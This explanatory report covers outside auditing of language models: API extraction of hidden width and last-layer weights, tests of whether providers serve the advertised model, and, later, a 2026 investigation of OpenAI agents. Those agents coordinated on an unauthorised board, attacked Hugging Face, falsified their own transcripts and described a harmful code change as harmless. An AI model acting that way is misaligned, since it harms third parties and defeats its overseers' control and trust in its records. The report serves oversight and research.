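For each token it produces, a language model passes a list of activations to its last layer, which turns them into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The number of activations in the list is the model's hidden width. It gives a rough idea of the model's total size, and many developers keep it secret. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the hidden width of five OpenAI models without seeing any of their weights.

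A toy model shows how this works. Its vocabulary has five words and its hidden width is two, so it reduces each prompt to two numbers before it scores the words. If these numbers are 1 and 2 for prompt A, and the last layer's weights for "wind" are 1 and 3, the score of "wind" is 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. An outsider sees only the scores:

| Prompt | sun | rain | snow | fog | wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
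| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

Every score for C is twice the score for A plus the score for B. For "wind", 2 × 7 + 6 = 20. Any other prompt would also give a combination of the rows for A and B, because the last layer receives only two numbers. The table therefore has rank two. An outsider who keeps adding prompts without finding a third independent row can conclude that the model uses a hidden width of two.

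Real tables have thousands of rows, and rounding errors keep them from matching exactly, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where each additional independent pattern suddenly contributes much less. They first tried this on six open-weight models whose width they could look up. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 small they got 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

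OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, not the whole row of scores, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five. A log-probability is the token's score minus an amount that is the same for every token, so they could compare the four with a fifth token and subtract the bias to recover the original score differences. They repeated this for the rest of the vocabulary and then for thousands of prompts.

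| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

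Carlini and colleagues could recover the last layer, but not its exact weights. In the toy model, doubling the first hidden number and halving every weight that multiplies it would leave all the scores unchanged, so nobody can find the exact weights from the scores. This mathematical limit on testing from outside is harmless, since the different sets of weights produce the same scores. A more serious limitation is that the last layer is a small part of a model, with about 6.5 percent of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B. They saw no obvious way to extend their method to the other layers.

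### What later interfaces still reveal

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Carlini and colleagues had suggested blocking queries that use both biases and log-probabilities, which would make the method about ten times as expensive. They also showed that a developer could falsify the measurement by adding random numbers before the last layer, which made GPT-2 small look as if it had a width of 1,024. An outsider's measurement of a model's width is therefore trustworthy only if the developer hasn't tried to disguise it.

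*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports instead that most providers return the log-probability of the one token the model chose and no longer let customers set logit biases. By either account, customers can see much less than in early 2024.

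Ellis and colleagues developed a method called NightVision for APIs of this kind. It uses prompts made of odd mixtures of scripts, emoji and Braille, which make the next token hard to predict, and sends each prompt many times. The output token varies between tries, and each try reveals one log-probability. Once many of the same tokens have come up for every prompt, the researchers can fill in a table of log-probabilities and estimate its rank.

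On 32 open-source models, NightVision found the exact width in four cases and came within 10 percent in 12, with an average error of 23 percent. By also timing how long a model took to begin its answer, it estimated the number of layers and weights. For models with at least 3 billion weights, these estimates were off by about 53 percent on average, even when the width estimate was accurate. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models of that size. At a dollar per million tokens, that would cost over $200,000, compared with at most $800 for an exact answer in 2024. Under the new restrictions, the width can still be estimated, but less accurately and at a much higher cost.

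Even outputs without probabilities can reveal information about a model. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that an API that ranked tokens by probability without giving the numbers would reveal an approximation of the last layer unless it kept the list short. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes what customers can learn if they see only the chosen token but can still add biases to token scores. Earlier methods could find the differences between scores but not the scores themselves, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

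The new method exploits rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of every number. If two tokens score 5.12 and 5.14, adding 1 to both gives 6.12 and 6.14, and the second token still scores higher. If they score 9.12 and 9.14, adding 1 gives 10.1 for both, and they tie. The difference was 0.02 in both cases, but the tie shows that the original scores were larger in the second. The researchers recovered the original scores this way for all 128 inputs they tried on a small open model, in each of three widely used programs for running language models. Developers could probably prevent this by subtracting the highest score from all the others before adding any bias.

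Recovering more of the last layer is possible in theory, but Finlayson and colleagues calculated in 2025 that it would be very expensive. The number of outputs their method must collect grows with the square of the hidden width. They estimated that collecting them would cost about $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. By their rough extrapolation, the calculation that follows would take thousands of years.

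A different approach is to estimate a model's size from what it has memorized. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. A model can't deduce such a date, so it must use some of its weights to store it. Li fitted a line relating the scores of 93 open-weight models to their known sizes, then used it to estimate the sizes of closed models. The 90 percent range extends by a factor of about three in each direction, so for an estimate of 600 billion weights it runs from about 200 billion to 1.8 trillion. Models that often refuse to answer may be larger than estimated. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, tests how well a model can continue well-known texts and obtains cautious lower limits on its size from text alone.

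### Whether a service runs the model it advertises

Customers may care more about whether they are getting the model they pay for than about its width. Many companies run Llama and other open-weight models for customers who don't have the computers to do it themselves. These companies can save money by quantising a model (storing its weights less precisely), and they may not tell anyone.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a service is running the same model as a reference copy that the auditor runs herself. She gives both the same prompts and compares their answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical copies will give different answers. But if the copies are identical, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other about as closely as two answers from the same copy resemble each other.

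To measure resemblance, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character or token. Let R be the average count for two reference answers, S the average for two answers from the service, and B the average for one of each. The distance between the models is

R + S − 2B

If R is 6, S is 8 and B is 5, the distance is 6 + 8 − (2 × 5) = 4. If the models are identical, the three averages should be about the same and the distance should be close to zero. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

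The test typically detected quantised or watermarked models 77 percent of the time when given about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. It was much worse at detecting a mild form of quantisation that halves the precision of the weights. It always detected substituted models, except within the Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of the substitutions for some pairs of models.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services, run by nine companies, that each offered one of four Llama models. Each test cost a dollar or less. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had released, though the test was set so that fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. All four of Perplexity's services failed, as did three of Amazon's. In one example, Meta's released model gave different publication details for a book each time, while three answers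 from Perplexity all named the same publisher and year. All the services from Azure and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, is a co-founder of Together AI.

A failed test doesn't show what the company changed or whether the change made the model worse. The distance between services was only moderately related to the difference in how well they solved programming problems. But some changes were large enough that Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

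A company that expects to be tested can make the test much less useful. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and answer those with the right model, or send only some queries to a cheaper one. Gao and colleagues' distance grows with the square of the share of altered answers, so if the cheaper model answers one query in ten, the distance is a hundredth of what it would be if that model answered them all. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to be more robust to such tricks, which can also detect models retrained for malicious purposes.

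All of these tests require answers that the auditor knows come from the right model. She can generate them herself if the weights are open, but for a closed model she has to get them from the developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the official services as the reference when it tested "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. One of them gave answers under the names GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini that were statistically distinguishable from the official ones. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers it sampled. With this approach, an auditor can check the official service itself only against its own earlier answers.

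A provider can attach a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer. But the provider has to cooperate, and the proofs take a long time to produce. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to generate a proof for one prediction by a small image classifier.

### What an interface leaves open

An auditor who suspects that a closed model has changed since her last test can compare its old and new answers. If they differ, she still doesn't know why. When full scores were available, she could sometimes narrow down the cause. In the toy model, the score of "snow" is always the sum of the scores of "sun" and "rain", and other models would have different patterns. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) explains that if the scores change but the pattern doesn't, the last layer is the same as before. The scores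 can't show whether the developer changed the hidden instructions it adds to every prompt or retrained other layers.

When investigators have only a model's text, it is hard even to establish which version produced it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to record the time and the stated API version with each conversation. But they list proof of a model's version as an unsolved problem, since a provider can update the model without announcing it. If someone complains that a chatbot gave them harmful advice in March, a harmless answer in May doesn't show that the complaint was false.

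Filters cause a similar difficulty. When a chatbot refuses a request, the model may have refused, or a separate program may have blocked the request before it reached the model. If a filter blocked it, the model may comply with a reworded request that gets past the filter. A developer can also withhold the chain of thought or show customers only a summary. An auditor then can't check whether the full reasoning contained something the answer left out, such as a remark that the prompt looked like a test.

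An auditor also can't be sure that the public gets the same answers she does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) mentions Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An auditor can guard against special treatment by using ordinary accounts under other names, but then she has only the access any customer has.

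The developer could look up the answers to all of these questions, so the obstacle is that it refuses others access. Releasing the weights removes only part of that obstacle.

### What the weights add

If a chatbot from a Chinese developer refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, the model may have learned to refuse, it may never have learned about the protests, or a filter may have removed its answer. When the developer has released the weights, a researcher can run the model on her own computers without any filter or hidden instructions. If it still refuses, she knows the refusal comes from the model.

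She can also repeat the test exactly, changing one word at a time and recording how the probability of refusal changes. Exact repetition is difficult through an API, even one that returns probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's API returned one of several slightly different sets of probabilities for the same prompt, perhaps because OpenAI ran copies of the model on different hardware.

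To find out whether the model contains information about the protests, she needs to change the model. She could look for a pattern of activations that appears when it refuses to answer and erase that pattern, much as Anthropic's researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku. If the model then describes the protests accurately, it must already have had the information. A false or confused description would be harder to interpret, because the edit might have caused it.

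She could also retrain the model on frank answers about other historical events. If it then describes the protests correctly, it probably learned about them before the retraining, since none of her examples mentioned them. Refusal is worth separating from ignorance because Li's results show that a policy of refusing can lower a model's score on obscure facts by tens of percentage points.

Retraining has side effects. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. After one pass through the examples, their test could distinguish the retrained model from the original more than half the time, even though the passages had nothing to do with programming. So a model that discusses Tiananmen only after retraining may have changed in other ways too. The researcher can check for this because she still has the original.

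Weights don't include the training data. If the model has no information about the protests, she can't tell whether the developer removed texts about them or just had very few. She usually doesn't have checkpoints either, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Without them, she can't find out whether the refusals began in pre-training or post-training.

The weights also don't show how people use the model. An auditor who wants to test it on typical prompts needs records of real conversations, which belong to whoever runs the service. The developer's own app may also run a different version from the one it released. And as the 31 Llama services showed, customers who use an open-weight model through another company's API may not be using the weights that researchers have studied.

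### Models with public training data

A few developers release almost everything. The research group EleutherAI released its Pythia family of language models with the training data and many checkpoints, and the Allen Institute for AI did the same with its Olmo family. If one of these models refused to discuss the protests, a researcher could search its training data for texts about them and find the first checkpoint that refused.

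Checkpoints also let researchers test how sensitive a measurement is. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues took the scores for one prompt from a Pythia model partway through its training. The scores fitted that checkpoint's pattern but not the patterns of the checkpoints just before and after it, or of any similar model they tried.

The 2026 study of token rankings went further by using the order in which a model ranks its tokens. Five words can be ordered in 120 ways, but a model with a hidden width of two can produce at most 20 of those orders. A real model can produce such a tiny share of all possible orders that a long enough ranking almost certainly fits only one model. Finlayson and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia model for one more step on one document from its training data. No weight changed by more than 0.000122, but the new model could not produce any of the complete rankings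 they had collected from the original.

They then tested several models to see how far down the list each could produce a ranking from the original. A model with random weights usually failed within the first 100 tokens. The fully trained version of the same model got much further, and further than another Pythia model that EleutherAI had trained on the same collection of texts without first removing duplicate documents. By this measure, the change in the data had a larger effect than the last part of training.

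This comparison is a simple experiment on training data, and it requires weights from more than one training run. But one pair of models can't show how much of the difference the duplicates caused, because training is sensitive to many small changes. Researchers would have to train several models on each version of the data to find out. The rankings also reflect only the last layer, so they don't show whether the duplicates changed anything a user would notice. Anyone can investigate that, since both models are public.

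The Tiananmen question would require a similar experiment. A researcher could train several models with texts about the protests and several without any, then compare their answers. This is affordable for a model with 70 million weights, like the smallest Pythia, but not for one the size of the leading chatbots.

### From open models to closed ones

Researchers study open models partly because they hope their findings will apply to closed ones. This works best when a finding depends on something both kinds of model are known to share. Carlini and colleagues' method worked on OpenAI's models because, like open models, they had a last layer that turned a short list of numbers into a long list of scores. The method didn't depend on what the models had learned or how large they were. OpenAI could also check the results, which rarely happens with claims about closed models.

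Finlayson and colleagues needed more assumptions when they used a similar method on a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024. Their measurements suggested a width of at most 4,600 to 4,650. Developers usually choose powers of two, and errors in the data would tend to make the estimate too high, so they guessed that the true width was 4,096. Most known models of that width have about 7 billion weights, so they suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about that many for each token. The weight estimate is much less certain than the measurement because it assumes OpenAI designs its models the way other developers do.

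Li's estimates also assume that closed models store facts about as efficiently as open ones. If a developer had a more efficient way of storing facts, Li's method would overestimate the size of its model. Some evidence from open models supports the assumption. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two. Newer open models also didn't store noticeably more facts per weight than older ones. But several closed models seem to be larger than any open-weight model, so Li has to extrapolate beyond the data to estimate their size.

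Differences in size make it risky to apply findings about the behaviour of small open models to large closed ones. The largest open-weight model in Li's sample has 1.6 trillion weights, and the Olmo 3 model in the rankings study has 8 billion. If some closed models are larger still, they have hundreds of times as many weights as the models whose training researchers can examine most thoroughly. A tendency that appears only in very large or very capable models won't show up in even well-controlled experiments on small ones.

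Gao and colleagues measured the distances between 13 models and found that those from the same family usually gave more similar answers than those of the same size. They suggest that this is because of the training data. But some generations of GPT were far apart, so a finding about one closed model may not apply to its successor.

A researcher can still use an open model to decide what to test in a closed one. If she finds that an open model's refusals depend on a few names and dates, she can remove those from her prompts and see whether a closed chatbot starts to answer. If it does, she has learned something useful about the chatbot's behaviour that others can check with an ordinary account. The chatbot may still use a different mechanism, since different networks can do the same job in different ways, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do for addition. To find out, somebody would have to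 edit the closed model's activations, which only the developer can do or permit.

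## Outside investigators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. An agent is a model that can run commands and work on a long task by itself. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices to study what the agents had done.

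Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report explains how they reached each finding and where they had to rely on others, so readers can judge how strong the evidence is.

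### Three visits and seven questions

The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation.

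At first, OpenAI gave the researchers two days. They began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought, and then received about 200 more and a copy of the message board. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the two days, the researchers wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how much was missing.

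On a second visit, they measured this by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the researchers' transcripts included the agent that wrote the message in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the activity. It then searched for every agent that had used the board, supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the earlier set, and invited the researchers back for two more days.

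They then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had posted them, and six more to a likely author. METR concludes that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. This is a fair best estimate, but the sample can't quite guarantee it. Since one of the 100 messages remained untraced, the share that came from elsewhere could be as high as about 4.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. This also assumes that the tracing, which was done by an AI model, was correct.

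The three visits were a rough test of how access affects an investigation, because the same investigators asked the same questions with more data each time. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They discovered only on the third visit that some agents had altered their own transcripts. They had also had more time by then, so the discovery can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

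### How many agents, and what they were after

The board held about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files. After grouping the fragments, the researchers counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. This count is fairly reliable because it depends mostly on the format of the entries.

The figure of 700 attackers required more judgment. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read every transcript and mark passages in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or clearly helped the attack. An agent that only searched the internet for Hugging Face passwords could count as an attacker, so a narrower definition would give a smaller number.

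The researchers relied on the chains of thought to explain why the agents attacked. Many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, as are perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in this test. They had found another way to produce the answers, but they wrote that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. Many therefore hoped to find information about the scoring program at Hugging Face.

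OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had, so their actions alone would have been very puzzling. The chains of thought explained those actions by showing that the agents were working from a false assumption.

The evidence is weaker on how common this motive was. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that had joined the attack in the busiest hour and tagged the reasons they gave. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 transcripts and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When it had to choose one main reason, it chose the scoring program for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. METR notes that the two were often hard to tell apart and that nobody had time to check the tags carefully.

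The split between 60 and 30 percent could therefore easily be wrong. The finding that most of these agents were interested in the scoring program is more reliable, since it would hold even if a third of the 97 tags were wrong. Agents that joined at other times may have had different reasons.

The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search found between three and six agents that considered warning a human, but none of them did. The result depends on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising such passages, and it had overlooked other things.

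### What limited the investigation

Most of the limits came from OpenAI's terms or from a shortage of time.

| Limit | Main obstacle | What could have reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates and questions | Refused access | Permission to study earlier and later events |
| No queries to the main model | Refused access | A secure copy for experiments |
| Redactions in the published report | Refused access, mainly for readers | Wider permission to publish |
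| Reliance on an AI model to read the transcripts | Cost | More people and much more time |
| No good method for judging what hundreds of agents are jointly doing | Missing concepts | Better ideas |
| Altered transcripts | None of the four, unless the transcript is the only evidence | A separate log that the agents couldn't reach |

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The researchers could not query it. OpenAI told them that its own staff couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI may have good safety reasons for locking the model away, but it could still choose to let an investigator use a copy.

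Without HPIM, the researchers couldn't do perturbation experiments on the model that mattered most. For example, they couldn't test whether the impossible tasks led to the attack by rerunning the test with only possible tasks and seeing whether the agents still broke out. Instead, they inferred from the transcripts that an impossible task drives agents to look widely for ways to cheat. This is plausible because agents often mentioned the impossible tasks, but nobody has tested it by changing the tasks.

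OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, when agents had already gained control of the system that stored it. Because the researchers had no transcripts from the week between the cut-off and the copy, they couldn't check whether agents had edited old messages. They thought this was unlikely but could not rule it out.

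The amount of text made the investigation expensive. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long. Even if they had averaged only a million, one person reading at an ordinary speed would have needed more than 30 working years to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers didn't have time to check properly.

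They did catch some errors. One of the AI analysts left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. Other analysts were too charitable. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and described it as a harmless test. The first AI analyst failed to make clear that this description was deceptive. A second analyst suggested the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

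GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR reports no specific sign that the model lied in its analysis but isn't confident that anyone would have noticed if it had. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote that the AI analysts' work was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

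The researchers could check some of their work. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so they estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from the others, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time. They had no known answers to check the motives against. One remedy would be to mix in transcripts of known misconduct and count how many the AI analysts find, much as researchers tested auditing tools on models with planted objectives.

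In at least 96 of the altered transcripts, about 7 percent, the record shows an agent running one command when something else happened. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They argue that if agents had learned to falsify records without leaving a trace, there would probably also be half-successful attempts, and they found none. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because their first search for deception missed these alterations and a later one still missed at least one agent that they knew had altered a transcript.

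If investigators have only the transcript, they also face a mathematical limit like Moore's, because two different sequences of events can produce the same transcript. A separate log of the commands would remove this limit.

Even with accurate records, the researchers sometimes didn't understand what they were reading. The agents' messages were extremely compressed. In one, an agent asked another to find a way to "bind" a "forge", and according to the report, nobody knows what this meant. One of the researchers, quoted in Mother Jones, said there aren't yet good approaches to understanding the aims of AI when many agents work together.

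OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought. The researchers' private report contained more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others for publication. In return, they could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report mentioning it, and they said it hadn't. They also disclose that some of their drafting and editing decisions were affected by knowing the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

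### Chain of thought as evidence

A chain of thought can mislead, so the researchers needed some reason to believe what these agents wrote. One reason is that the agents didn't seem to be writing for an audience. Even agents that planned to falsify the record of their actions stated the plan in their chain of thought, and a search for agents that tried to manipulate their own chain of thought found none. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so training has put little pressure on the models to make them look good.

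The researchers could also compare an agent's reasoning with the commands it ran and the messages it posted. For example, one agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access and asked the other agents for permission. Another agent reasoned that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access) and posted a veto. The first agent noted the veto in its chain of thought and seems to have dropped the idea. When the reasoning, messages and actions match this closely, the reasoning is probably related to what the agents did.

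But this doesn't prove that a stated reason caused an action. An agent that wrote it should continue because its peers were continuing might have continued anyway. A researcher could test this by removing the other agents' messages, or deleting the sentence from the chain of thought, and rerunning the model from that point many times. That would again require access to HPIM.

Investigators may not be able to rely on this kind of evidence for long. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor. If developers penalise bad intentions in a chain of thought, a model may also learn to leave them out and behave just as badly. If the agents in the Hugging Face attack had left out their intentions, investigators would still have known from their actions that hundreds of them took part, but might never have found out that the agents were trying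 to get past a check that didn't exist.

Outsiders also depend on developers for access to models' raw chains of thought. In a trial that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that it notes any removals by the four companies that were important to its conclusions.

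### The terms of embedded evaluation

An embedded evaluator is an auditor who works inside a developer's offices or systems. METR and Redwood each embedded one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort and used OpenAI's computers, which never left the building.

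This gave them deep access, but they could tell the public relatively little. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and everyone else got a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they could in some earlier evaluations. The evaluators found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

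In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers this kind of access. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one on the risks of automating AI research. Reviewers of a report test the company's written case, while embedded evaluators may also find things the company left out.

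OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi quotes the main terms.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
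| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms for publication are better than those of the summer trial. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

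One of the claims Apollo will test is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to undermine the company. If the claim turns out to be false, the chain of thought will be much less useful to every other investigator.

Critics mainly complain that none of this is what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual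 property or technical difficulty.

Some of the criticism came from former staff. Mikita Balesni wrote that, in the week he left OpenAI, he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they had to do this after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer. thezvi reports that Balesni and two other safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed think the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide things. All three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had reportedly dismissed them for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

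According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says evaluators will receive some of the same resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data and model checkpoints. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Developers' usual concern about leaks to rivals applies to embedded evaluation too. OpenAI says that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

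This is far more than any customer can see, and it may be enough to test the claims that OpenAI has agreed to submit. It's less suited to finding problems that nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason for using outside assessors. Von Arx says interviews also protect against blind spots, because employees can tell an evaluator what she is missing. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers learned of the altered transcripts only because they questioned the first set of data and OpenAI agreed to supply more.

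METR had proposed a broader study. Its October proposal said independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed. None of the four agreements covers checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which thezvi considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator.

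More access may also make evaluators less independent. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal to many outside auditors who see less but are more independent. METR takes no payment from the companies for such work, although it accepts free computing. Goodfire's independence is easier to question, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire declined. These evaluators' findings could still be accurate, and others could confirm them with the same access.

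### What the law can demand

The companies invited all these evaluators, but in the European Union, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model. The Commission can do this if the information it has requested isn't enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the law, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts, and it may ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

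The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack, but it might not have covered the main model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they go on the market, and OpenAI said that HPIM was a research model it did not intend to release. The Commission would have had a much stronger claim to examine GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues still described the six-day study by METR and Redwood as the only external investigation of the incident, which suggests that the Commission had not publicly used Article 92.

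California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Goyal and colleagues explain that developers have to report only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. These agents broke into another company's systems, but they did so during an evaluation.

California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can also give investigators access, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its employees testify. The California suit could produce the internal messages that OpenAI has not shown its evaluators, although the court may keep some confidential.

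The United States has no general equivalent of Article 92. OpenAI says its four agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed in September. The accord is voluntary, so if OpenAI narrowed an evaluator's access, the accord would not give anyone the legal power to restore it.
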